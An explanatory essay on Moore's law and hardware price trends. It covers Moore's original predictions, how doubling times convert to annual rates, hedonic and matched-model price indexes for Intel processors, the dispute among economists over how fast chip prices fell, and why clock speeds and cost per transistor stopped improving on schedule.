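# Moore's law as a planning assumption: the record of hardware prices and the rules built on it

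## What Moore's law says and how rules come to depend on it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which most people now put at two years. It is an empirical trend with no physical law behind it. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965. Computing grew cheaper at a roughly exponential rate for about five decades, and people began to plan on it. Cryptographers used the trend to estimate how long a secret would stay safe. Designers of digital currencies, legislators and budget officers wrote expectations about hardware into rules meant to last a decade or more. Whether such a rule works depends on what doubles and how fast, and Moore revised his account of both within ten years.

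### Moore's two predictions

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon carrying many electronic components made together. Factories make many chips at once on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut it up. In the mid-1960s a chip cost more than the same circuit wired from separate parts, and the main buyer was the military. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that chips would become cheaper than separate parts. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. It also increases the chance of a defect, so the yield (the share of chips that work) falls, and beyond a certain number of components the cost per component rises again. The number that gives the lowest cost per component changes from year to year. Moore put it at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970,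 at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

That cheapest size had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason why it should not keep doing so for at least ten more, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. This is the original Moore's law. The Computer History Museum's *1965* says he drew his line through only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. In a Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), he said that he had no sense of how precise the forecast was and that his argument had not needed precision.

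Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) identified three sources of the growth. At a doubling every year, the number of components on the most complex chips should have risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines, which fit more components into each unit of area, for about 32. Together these make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", largely the removal of wasted space between components. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest design, a charge-coupled memory chip, already packed its parts almost as tightly as possible. He therefore expected the doubling time to increase from one year to two by the end of the decade.

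This forecast was better than the 1965 one because it looked at causes, but its timing was still off. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that he had put the change of slope five years out because he knew Intel had denser charge-coupled memories on the way. Stray radiation from the packaging turned out to wipe bits from these memories, so Intel brought out no more of them, and the slower rate set in at once. Five years of yearly doubling is a factor of 32, and five years at the slower rate is a factor of 5.7, so the timing error alone could make the forecast nearly six times too high. In the same speech, Moore also expected wafers to keep widening about as fast as chips. A colleague later pointed out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across in 2000, whereas real wafers reached about 12 inches.

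There is also some doubt about whether the first prediction came true. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, pointed out that between 1965 and 1975 Moore switched from the chip with the cheapest components to the most complex chip available. The chip behind his 1975 data point held 16,384 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the predicted 65,000 components. Tuomi concluded that the prediction was wrong, whereas Moore remembered the real chips as scattering closely around his line. Both descriptions are fair, because a chip with a quarter of the expected components sits close to the line on a chart that covers a 65,000-fold range, but the factor of four would have mattered to anyone whose rule depended on the number.

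### Where "18 months" came from

The most widely quoted doubling time, 18 months, did not come from Moore. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) reported that Moore credited the figure to David House, an Intel executive. House had estimated that the trend in transistors, the tiny switches that make up most of a modern chip's components, would make computer performance double every 18 months. His estimate allowed for chips becoming faster as well as holding more transistors.

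Flamm (2020) derives the same figure another way in *Measuring Moore's Law*. From the mid-1970s, a new generation of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, arrived about every three years with four times as many bits as the previous one, which is equivalent to doubling about every 18 months.

People soon applied the 18-month figure to transistors on a processor, although neither of these claims was about them. Tuomi found that Intel's own website in 2002 attributed the figure to the 1965 paper. The chip industry's official roadmap for 2001 defined Moore's law the same way, but used a three-year doubling time for its near-term processor forecasts.

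Tuomi also checked the doubling rate against Intel's transistor counts, which few people had done. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months from the 1971 figure would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.4 billion more transistors than it had, and doubling every two years would have given it about 10 million more. The count doubled every two years and a little more on average, but the pace was uneven. Doubling took roughly 22 months in the first decade, then 33, then 54 across the Pentium families of the 1990s, before growth sped up late in the period.

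### Doubling times and annual rates

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor every year. If it grows by a fraction g a year, its doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1+g), where ln is the natural logarithm. Conversely, a doubling time of T years means annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1. The last column of the table covers a cost that halves in the same interval.

| Doubling time | Annual growth | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 20 years | Annual fall, if a cost halves instead |
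|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 10,321-fold | 37% |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | 1,024-fold | 29% |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 16-fold | 256-fold | 24% |
| 3 years | 26% | 10-fold | 102-fold | 21% |

Growth of 41 percent a year in what a dollar buys is the same trend as a fall of 29 percent a year in price, and the two rates are easy to mix up when copying from one document to another. Confusing doubling times can cause a larger error, as the 20-year column shows. Doubling times of 18 months and three years can both pass for "Moore's law, more or less", but after two decades their results differ a hundredfold.

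Charts of these trends nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which equal vertical steps stand for equal multiples. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. Moore's 1965 chart had one step per doubling, and he later admitted that this made it hard to see that he was extrapolating from sixty components to sixty thousand. The scale also makes errors look smaller. When Tuomi fitted an exponential to Intel's processors, the Pentium II of 1997 missed the curve by about 70 percent, which looks slight on an axis that spans fourteen doublings.

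### Why a component count is neither a speed nor a price

People who rely on Moore's law usually want to know about price-performance, the amount of computing that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, but Moore counted components. Tuomi traced how people extended the law from component counts to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, and then to the price of that power, and each step adds an assumption.

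Take cost first. Flamm writes the manufacturing cost of a component as a product:

cost per component = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × area per component

The second term fell on a schedule. Each technology node, meaning a generation of chip manufacturing, cut the smallest feature on a chip by about 30 percent in each direction, which halves the area a component needs. If the first term holds steady, cost per component halves with every node, falling 21 percent a year when nodes come every three years and almost 30 percent when they come every two. If processing a given area of silicon becomes more expensive, cost per component falls more slowly or stops falling, regardless of the component count. The count can also rise because chips get bigger, and doubling both the components and the area leaves the silicon cost per component unchanged. Count and cost changed at different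 rates even in Moore's 1965 figures, where the component count doubled every year while cost fell tenfold over five years, or by half every 18 months.

The price a buyer pays depends on supply and demand as well as the maker's cost. In the 1997 interview, Moore said that DRAM prices had dropped 80 percent in a year. They fell because of a glut, not because factories had become five times more efficient. In a glut, a company with an expensive plant will sell at any price above the cost of making one more chip.

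Predicting speed from transistor counts also requires assuming that the added transistors do something useful for the buyer's program and that the rest of the machine keeps up with them. In 1998 Intel sold a 300 MHz Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors and, within months, a version called the 300A with 19 million. By Tuomi's account the extra transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip, so the higher count does not imply that the 300A computed two and a half times as fast. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, list limits on performance that are unrelated to transistor density, among them the connections between components and the rate at which data reach the processor. They also note that processor clock speeds, the number of steps a chip takes each second, levelled off in about 2005. House's version of the law depended on rising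 clock speeds.

Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". A planner cares mostly about the claim on cost, and a transistor count is not evidence for it.

### How the forecast became a target

A new node needs light sources, lenses, materials, factory automation and design software that all work at the smaller scale, and different firms supply them. A lens maker gains little by being ready two years before everyone else, so suppliers need a shared date to plan around, and Moore's curve gave them one. Moore said in 1997 that Japanese memory makers became formidable competitors once they saw that each generation held four times as much as the last, because they could then plan for the next. He also said the law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies kept up with the curve for fear of losing business if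 they fell behind.

The coordination became explicit in the early 1990s. According to Flamm, SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a roadmap to bring new nodes forward and so help US chip makers. It grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a shared timetable for equipment suppliers, chip makers and their customers. The interval between nodes, which had been three years, fell to two from the mid-1990s until 2014. Moore took the change as a strong example of awareness driving the industry, in that firms recognised the three-year cycle and then aimed for a two-year one to get ahead of each other.

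Tuomi disagrees, attributing the industry's progress to unusual economic conditions, in which the supply of technology ran ahead of demand, rather than to Moore's law. Flamm's own chronology also gives some reason for caution, since Intel had begun adopting nodes every two years by the early 1990s to catch up with the memory makers. Competition might have produced part of the acceleration without any roadmap. Still, the industry set out to shorten the cycle and the cycle did shorten, which is decent evidence that the roadmaps had some effect, though there is no way to test what would have happened without them.

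The historical trend partly reflects the effort spent sustaining it. Moore put Intel's research spending at about $2.5 billion in 1997, up from $1.9 billion the year before, and said that advances the company used to make "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. The trend can end if companies stop paying for this work, and planners may not be able to see that coming from past figures.

### What a hardware-dependent rule is

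A rule is hardware-dependent if its effect changes with how much computing a given amount of money buys. It need not mention that computers get cheaper, and often its drafters never wrote that assumption down.

Suppose a parliament sets up a weather office. The statute requires the office to double the computation behind its daily forecast every two years and gives it $1 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to rent machines at current prices. After ten years, the office must run 32 times the original computation. If price-performance has doubled every two years, the budget covers this exactly. If the doubling time is 2.5 years, the bill is $2 million. If it is three years, the bill is about $3.2 million, rising to about $10 million in year twenty. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, the office needs only about $315,000 in year ten. The drafters have assumed a two-year doubling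 time, which is one row of the table above, perhaps without knowing that there were others.

To make that bet deliberately, they would first choose the quantity that matters, which here is the price of running weather simulations on rented machines rather than a transistor count. They would then study that price's record, far enough back to see whether its rate of change had shifted before, and forecast it over the life of the statute with a margin of error. The rule could be a fixed sum, a schedule of increases or a link to a published price series, and they would choose among these after making the forecast, because the right form depends on how wrong the forecast might be. Finally, they would check the rule in use. With a three-year doubling time, the weather office's bill would be about $1.6 million in year four, early enough for parliament to change the duty or the budget, provided that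 somebody has the job of comparing the bill with the forecast.

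## Choosing which hardware quantity to follow and measuring its price

The drafters of the weather office's statute should start from the price of running simulations on rented machines, because that is what the office pays. Other rules depend on other hardware quantities, and these have improved at different rates. Flamm estimated that from 2005 to 2016 Intel's desktop processors became about 17 percent faster each year at running a single task of whole-number arithmetic. Their throughput, the work they did when running many copies of the task at once, grew by about 25 percent a year. Single-task speed therefore doubled every 4.4 years and throughput every 3.1. A rule that refers only to "computer performance" could mean either measure, and over those eleven years the two readings would have diverged by a factor of about two.

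### Which quantity suits which rule

| Quantity | What it measures | Rules it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per unit area of silicon | Timetables for chip makers and their suppliers |
| Cost per transistor | Manufacturing cost, before the seller's margin | Chip makers' investment plans |
| Single-task speed | How fast one calculation runs when its steps must follow in order | Cryptographic delays that more machines should not shorten |
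| Parallel throughput | Work per second when many tasks run at once | Server capacity; with a price attached, the cost of trying every key |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Arithmetic rate that a dollar buys | Budgets for scientific computing and AI |
| Energy per operation | Electricity behind each calculation | Power budgets; currencies secured by spending electricity |
| Memory per dollar | Data that a dollar's worth of chips can hold | Limits on how much data participants must keep |

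In the late 1990s it hardly mattered whether a planner followed single-task speed or throughput, since Flamm estimates that the first grew 58 percent a year and the second 62 percent. Their growth rates diverged after clock speeds levelled off and chip makers began putting several cores, each a complete processor, on one chip. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can be split into parts that run at the same time. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a program's running time cannot be split, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster.

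Hardware buyers tend to pay too little attention to energy, because electricity is the main running cost of computing. Suppose hardware and electricity each make up half the cost of a calculation. If hardware prices halve every two years and energy per operation stays the same, after four years the hardware is 75 percent cheaper but the total cost has fallen by only 37.5 percent.

### Choices inside a measure

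Two people can both follow FLOP/s per dollar and arrive at very different figures. Peak performance is the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked at every step. Achieved performance is the rate a real program gets, which is lower because the units spend time waiting for data. What the buyer ends up with also depends on the rest of the machine and how much it is used:

useful FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × share of time in use × lifetime in seconds) ÷ (price of the whole machine + running costs)

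An imaginary chip costs $10,000, lasts four years and has a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s. Running at peak for all four years, it would deliver about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. If the rest of the machine and its electricity cost another $10,000, and programs reach 40 percent of peak and run 70 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 1.8 × 10^17, a seventh as much.

The gap between peak and achieved performance distorts a growth rate only if the gap changes. If new chips are harder to use fully, and the share of peak that programs achieve falls from 40 to 20 percent over a decade, achieved performance grows by only half the factor that peak performance does.

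The number format can shift a series in the same way. The format sets how many bits a computer uses to store each number, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Suppose that halving the length doubles the peak rate, and a ten-year series switches to the shorter format halfway through. If the peak rate in the original format grew 16-fold over the decade, the series would show 32-fold growth, and the doubling time would appear to be 2 years instead of 2.5. Many AI programs can use short numbers but some scientific simulations cannot, so a rule should name the format that the programs it covers can use.

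The usual way to measure achieved performance is a benchmark, a fixed set of programs that testers run on every machine. The best-known processor benchmarks come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include makers of servers and processors. Its "speed" score measures a single task, and its "rate" score measures many copies running together. The tester still chooses how many copies to run in the rate test.

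Measuring price also means choosing between purchase and rental prices. A buyer has to guess how long the machine will last and how busy it will be, while a rental price already includes the provider's guesses and a margin. The weather office rents, so it should follow rental prices. Posted rental prices can stay unchanged for long periods, though. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, note that prices of cloud computing (computing rented over the internet) mostly change when one product replaces another.

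The choice of product to follow also matters. *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors* (Sawyer and So, 2018) compares three Intel chips with almost equal speed scores of 73, 71 and 72. Their rate scores, which measure throughput, were 132, 183 and 328, and their prices were $117, $339 and $999. The cheapest chip gave about 1.1 points of throughput per dollar and the most expensive about 0.3. A price series that follows the best chip on sale is therefore a poor guide to the cost of computing for a buyer who can use many cheap ones.

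### How a matched-model index works

A price index has to separate changes in price from changes in the product. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index tracks what domestic producers receive for their goods. For processors, it long separated the two by matching models, which means comparing each product's price only with the same product's earlier price. The imaginary price list below shows the method at its worst.

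| Chip | Speed | Price in year one | Price in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| B | 200 | $200 | $200 |
| C | 200 | not yet on sale | $100 |
| D | 400 | not yet on sale | $200 |

The statistician first picks out the chips on sale in both years, A and B, and divides each one's second-year price by its first-year price. Both ratios are 1. The statistician then averages the ratios, usually with a geometric mean and with weights for sales if anyone knows them, and multiplies last year's index by the result. The index stays at 100, even though a speed of 200 now costs $100 instead of $200. Chips C and D enter the calculation only in year three, when they have an earlier price to compare with.

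If the maker had cut A to $50 and B to $100 in response to its own new chips, both ratios would have been 0.5 and the index would have fallen to 50, the correct value. Matching models works when sellers reprice old products to compete with new ones.

### How a hedonic index works

A hedonic index compares different products by estimating what their characteristics are worth. The statistician fits an equation to the prices, such as:

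ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + d × (1 in year two, 0 in year one)

Here b describes how price rises with speed, and d measures how much the price of a given speed changed between the years. The index changes by e^d − 1. For newly launched chips alone (A and B in year one, C and D in year two), the equation fits exactly with b = 1 and d = −0.69, a fall of 50 percent. For all six prices in the table, the best fit has b = 0.6 and d = −0.21, a fall of 19 percent. The estimated fall is smaller because the prices of A and B did not change.

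The three calculations give price falls of zero, 19 and 50 percent from the same price list. Which one is right depends on whether anyone still buys A and B at the posted prices. If the maker had repriced them, all three calculations would have given 50 percent.

Statisticians can also use the estimated values to adjust the price of a single replacement product. In an older regression for personal computers, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, each extra megahertz of clock speed was worth $3.53 and each extra megabyte of working memory was worth $1.69. Suppose a new model costs $50 more than the one it replaces and has 100 more megahertz and 64 more megabytes. The improvements are worth about $461, so the index should record a price cut of about $411.

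### The dispute over Intel's prices

In the 2000s Intel's price list became less suited to matched-model indexes and closer to the table above. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the price of every desktop processor launched in 2000 and 2001 within four quarters of launch. It did so for about 60 percent of those launched between 2004 and 2009 and about 20 percent of those launched between 2010 and 2012. In a later example from Adams and Sawyer, Intel launched a processor at $182 in 2015 and replaced it in 2017 with one that had an 11 percent higher base clock speed at the same price. A matched-model index records no price change from this replacement.

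Byrne and colleagues therefore built hedonic indexes from Intel's posted prices. Their preferred version uses the SPEC speed score as its only measure of quality, and only the first four quarterly prices of each chip. They dropped later prices because these could mislead. Intel might have been giving large customers growing, unposted discounts on older chips, or customers might have stopped buying those chips at the posted prices. The annual price declines were as follows.

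| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Speed score, early prices (preferred) | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Speed score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Chip characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

All four measures agree for the period when Intel was repricing old chips, as they should, and diverge afterwards. The last row uses technical characteristics such as clock speed, number of cores and power instead of the speed score. Byrne and colleagues rejected this measure because it implies that chip quality barely improved after 2004, whereas benchmark scores kept rising. They also pointed out that the average posted price of new chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013 before any adjustment for quality, so the quality-adjusted fall had to be larger.

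That last argument is weakened because it covers only chips with SPEC scores. Between 2000–04 and 2010–13, the average launch price of those chips fell from $511 to $210, while the average for chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170. Byrne and colleagues found that prices moved similarly in the two groups, but they used a matched-model index, which they say fails in the later years.

Flamm used the same price lists and reached the opposite conclusion. His hedonic index compares each price list with the next, covers all of Intel's desktop processors at every age, and controls for many characteristics, including each chip's underlying design. The index fell 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, 35 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, 13 percent a year from 2009 to late 2010, and 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

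Flamm attributes the steady 42 percent to omitted variables. A chip's price depends on its production cost as well as its performance, and two chips with the same score can cost different amounts to make. Flamm simulated a market in which the price of any given chip fell by $10. A regression that included the chips' features estimated a fall of $10.22, while one that included only speed estimated $75. The simulation shows that omitting variables can cause a large error, but because Flamm chose its numbers, it cannot show how large the error was for Intel.

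Flamm also tested for hidden discounts by comparing Intel's posted prices with internet retail prices for 163 processors between 2000 and 2010. He found no change in the relationship between the two after 2006. Byrne and colleagues replied that small buyers might well pay posted prices while large computer makers get discounts, which would not show up in retail prices. Neither side has Intel's transaction prices, so this part of the dispute remains unresolved.

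The most useful evidence comes from Sawyer and So, then economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They re-ran the preferred regression for 2009–13 and got a similar fall of 45 percent a year. They then kept the early prices and changed only the measures of quality. The fall was 30 percent with the rate score in place of the speed score, and 9 percent with both scores and seven technical characteristics. Across all 512 combinations of the nine variables, the average fall was 14 percent, and the speed score alone gave the steepest. So most of the gap came from the choice of quality measure, not from the restriction to early prices. The three chips at $117, $339 and $999 help explain why, because a regression that includes only the speed score treats them as the same product.

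Flamm's index has a weakness too: it can miss price cuts that come through new designs. In the imaginary price list, if we add a variable for the new design shared by C and D, the equation attributes their entire price advantage to the design, and the estimated fall drops from 19 percent to zero. Adams and Sawyer found the same effect in real data from 2017. When they added variables marking chips that had just arrived or were about to leave, the time term measured only the prices of continuing chips, which had not changed. If Intel delivered its price cuts mainly through new designs, Flamm's method would miss much of them. For 2009–13, a fall of between 9 and 30 percent a year fits the evidence better than either 42 percent or Flamm's 3.5 percent for the years after 2010.

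The official computer price index fell slowly, which is another reason to doubt the steepest figure. If processor prices had kept falling by over 40 percent a year, computer prices should have reflected some of that decline. Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope for Better Economic Times Ahead* quotes Byrne, Oliner and Sichel acknowledging this as a new puzzle. They suspected that the computer index might have measurement problems of its own.

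### What a contract would have paid

Suppose a supplier agreed to provide a fixed amount of processor performance each year for $1 million, adjusted by a price index. The working-paper version of Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* gives rates of price change for the five years from 2008 to 2013. The closest five-year period in Flamm's index runs from January 2009 to January 2014.

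| Index in the contract | Average annual fall | Payment after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Byrne and colleagues | 43% | $60,000 |
| Official producer price index | 8% | $659,000 |
| Flamm | 7% | $688,000 |

The contract pays eleven times as much under the official index as under the index of Byrne and colleagues. The gap is not explained by the official index's wider coverage, which includes laptop and server chips and other makers such as AMD. Byrne and colleagues found almost the same price falls as the official index when they applied a similar matched-model method to Intel's desktop processors alone. If the supplier's costs fell by 14 percent a year, the work would cost about $470,000 by the end of the contract. The supplier would then be paid far less than its costs under the Byrne index, and the customer would overpay by 40 percent under the official one.

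The choice of formula matters much less than the choice of quality variables. When Adams and Sawyer applied four hedonic formulas to the same characteristics for one quarter of 2017, the estimated price declines ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 percent. They also concluded that no formula gives the one true rate without further assumptions about buyers or producers. The parties to a contract therefore have to agree on how to define the rate.

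Even a perfect price index would include the seller's profit margin. Flamm notes that Intel began a determined effort to raise its margins in about 2010, just as measured price falls became small. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warn against inferring the pace of technological progress from chip prices "even over moderately long periods". A buyer's budget should include the margin, because the buyer pays it. Someone estimating hardware prices twenty years ahead should be more careful about extending past price trends, because margins cannot keep rising forever.

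### The loss of good price data

Flamm warns that the data behind such indexes have been getting worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its processor index in 2015, apparently because of confidentiality, so a contract tied to it would have lost its reference series. The consultancy figures behind Flamm's long series for memory chips are no longer available, and the website that supplied his retail prices has closed. Intel stopped publishing the area and transistor count of most of its processors in about 2010, and Flamm found no new public figures on its manufacturing costs after 2017. Intel kept publishing its price list, but from 2014 the prices of existing chips rarely changed, so the list gives statisticians few price changes to measure.

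The method behind a price series can also change while the series keeps its name. In January 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began using a hedonic model for desktop processors within its broader semiconductor index. It planned to re-estimate the model every quarter and said the variables might change each time. It later added a correction term to the formula that converts the regression result into a price change. These are sensible improvements for a statistical agency, but each could alter what a contract tied to the index pays, even if nothing about the hardware had changed.

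Anyone who ties a rule to an outside series should therefore write down what happens if the publisher stops or revises it, including which series comes next, how to join the two, and who decides if the parties disagree. A large buyer can also keep its own record. The weather office could run the same simulation once a year on whatever machines it then rents and record the bill. That figure would reflect achieved speed, the right number format, the whole system and the price paid, including any discount. When the test program goes out of date, the office can run the old and new versions side by side for a year, so that the change of program does not look like a change in price.

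## Why chip costs fell for decades and how the fall slowed

Computing was getting cheaper well before chips existed. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of calculation from 1850, when clerks did it by hand, to 2006, using data on 253 devices. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes about seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

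Almost all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. Until then, productivity in calculation grew by around 3 percent a year, probably about as fast as in the rest of the economy. A break in 1944 fits best in Nordhaus's statistical test, though the neighbouring years fit nearly as well. He compared the median device of each period with that of the next. The table converts his logarithmic rates into ordinary annual percentage falls.

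| Change between periods | Annual fall in cost | Years for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1% | 63 |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5% | 13 |
| 1940s to 1950s | 32% | 1.8 |
| 1950s to 1960s | 35% | 1.6 |
| 1960s to 1970s | 27% | 2.2 |
| 1970s to 1980s | 25% | 2.4 |
| 1980s to 1990s | 52% | 0.9 |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 45% | 1.1 |

Vacuum tubes and then separate transistors drove the first decades of rapidly falling costs, so chips continued a trend that older hardware had begun. This gives some support to the view that a new technology will take over when chips stop improving. But the rate of decline was never steady. Ten years at the rate between the 1970s and the 1980s would cut the cost 18-fold, compared with about 1,700-fold at the rate that followed.

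The differences between decades are less reliable than the overall trend. Nordhaus had to join tests of addition speed to modern benchmarks and left out software, and estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three. A threefold error hardly matters in a seven-trillion-fold fall, but it could noticeably change the rate for a single decade.

### How smaller transistors became cheaper

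Flamm calculates the cost of a transistor by multiplying the processing cost per area of working silicon by the silicon area per transistor. Most of the fall in chip costs follows from these two terms. Each new manufacturing node halved the area per transistor. If the processing cost per area stays constant, the cost per transistor falls by about 21 percent a year when nodes come every three years (0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.79) and by almost 30 percent when they come every two (0.5^(1/2) ≈ 0.71). Flamm treats these rates as a minimum for the quality-adjusted fall, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, and because designers found ways to pack them more tightly.

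The constant processing cost is surprising, since each new node was more expensive to run than the last. Between 1983 and 1998, the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon rose by 5.5 percent a year. On its own, that would have slowed the annual fall in transistor cost from 21 to 16 percent. But the share of chips that worked was rising, so the cost of working silicon rose more slowly. Chip makers also moved periodically to wider wafers. Many manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once, so a wafer with more than twice the area does not cost twice as much to process.

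Figures that Intel gave its investors in 2012 suggest that switching from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers cut cost per transistor once by roughly a third, on top of the usual gain from a new node. Cost per transistor fell by 68 percent at the node that included the switch, compared with about 50 percent at the nodes immediately before and after it.

### Intel's costs from 130 nm to 14 nm

Nodes are named in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. The names once referred to a physical length on the chip but are now closer to labels. In 2015 Intel published both terms of the identity for seven nodes, scaling each term to equal 1 at the 130 nm node to hide the dollar amounts. Flamm read the numbers off Intel's chart.

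| Node | First Intel product | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

At 90 nm, for example, a transistor took up 0.62 of its former area, and each unit of area cost 1.09 times as much. The cost per transistor therefore fell to 0.68 of its former level, a drop of 32 percent over two years, or about 18 percent a year. Down to 22 nm, area per transistor fell by 38 percent at each node instead of the ideal 50, mainly because the wiring between transistors was becoming more complex. Processing cost per unit of area rose at every node, and by 29 percent at the last one.

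New nodes still arrived every two years throughout this period, so Moore's law was on schedule by the industry's calendar. But cost per transistor fell only ninefold in twelve years, while halving every two years would have cut it 64-fold. It halved about every 3.8 years, based on a chart supporting Intel's case that the law still held.

Intel's 2012 and 2015 figures for cost per transistor differ enough that planners have reason to be careful with both. Between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes, the cost fell almost ninefold in the 2012 figures but less than fourfold in the 2015 figures. The annual fall slowed from about 30 to 18 percent in the 2012 figures, but in the 2015 figures it sped up at 14 nm. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the area that transistors occupied on real chips to a theoretical area based on its design rules. He also finds it odd that area fell by exactly 38 percent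 at five nodes in a row, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The first benefit to disappear was speed. Until the early 2000s, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without making the chip hotter. This pattern is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who also invented DRAM. It follows from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

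power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

A transistor's capacitance is the charge it must move for each volt. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage to 0.7 of their old values, its capacitance also falls to 0.7 and the square of its voltage falls to 0.49. It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so it falls to about 0.49 of its old value. The transistor also takes up half the area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

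The pattern broke because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At low voltages, transistors leak too much current when switched off. If the voltage stays constant in the example, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. By about 2004 the heat required expensive cooling, so Intel and its competitors gave up on raising clock speeds and put more cores on each chip instead.

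Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, separates the two sources of speed that chip designers had relied on. Each generation's clock ran about 1.4 times as fast as the previous one's. Each generation also had twice as many transistors, which gave another factor of 1.41 under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a processor's performance rises with the square root of its transistor count. Together the two roughly doubled performance. Without the faster clock, only the factor of 1.41 remains, which is 19 percent a year over a two-year generation.

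Flamm found that growth in single-task speed dropped from 58 percent a year in the late 1990s to 33–34 percent in 2000–2004, and then to 17 percent from 2005. The doubling time rose from 18 months to 2.4 years and then to 4.4 years. House's 18-month doubling time was therefore accurate for processor speed in the late 1990s, but anyone who kept using it after 2005 would have overestimated speed by a factor of about 20 within a decade.

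Adding cores only postponed the heat problem. Research that Flamm cites projected that by 2018 as much as half of a chip might have to be switched off at any moment to stay within its heat limit. Desktop machines already slow their clocks or idle some cores when a program would otherwise run all of them at full speed. Parallel throughput faces fewer obstacles than single-task speed, but heat limits it too.

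### The wafer that never arrived, and rising costs below 28 nm

In 2005 Intel's chief manufacturing technologist showed a chart in which 450 mm wafers arrived at the 22 nm node and brought processing costs down again. Intel introduced that node in 2012 on 300 mm wafers, and the industry has still not moved to 450 mm. If the larger wafer had again cut costs by about a third, processing cost at 22 nm would have been around 1.25 in the table above instead of 1.93. Costs had also risen between earlier wafer changes, but this time no larger wafer arrived to bring them back down.

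At about the same time, companies that design chips but pay foundries to make them began to complain that their transistors were no longer getting cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20/22 nm generation for their graphics chips and waited five years for the next one. A Samsung foundry executive said the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm.

Intel was reporting large falls in cost during the same years. Flamm attributes this to Intel's scale. A factory needs a set of masks, which work like stencils, to print each chip design on silicon. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. The 14 nm masks add $2,000 to $3,600 to the cost of each wafer in a fairly large order of 5,000. In an order of 500, they add $20,000 to $36,000 per wafer, several times the cost of processing it. Intel could spread the cost of its masks over hundreds of millions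 of processors a year. The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million at 90 nm to about $270 million at 16/14 nm.

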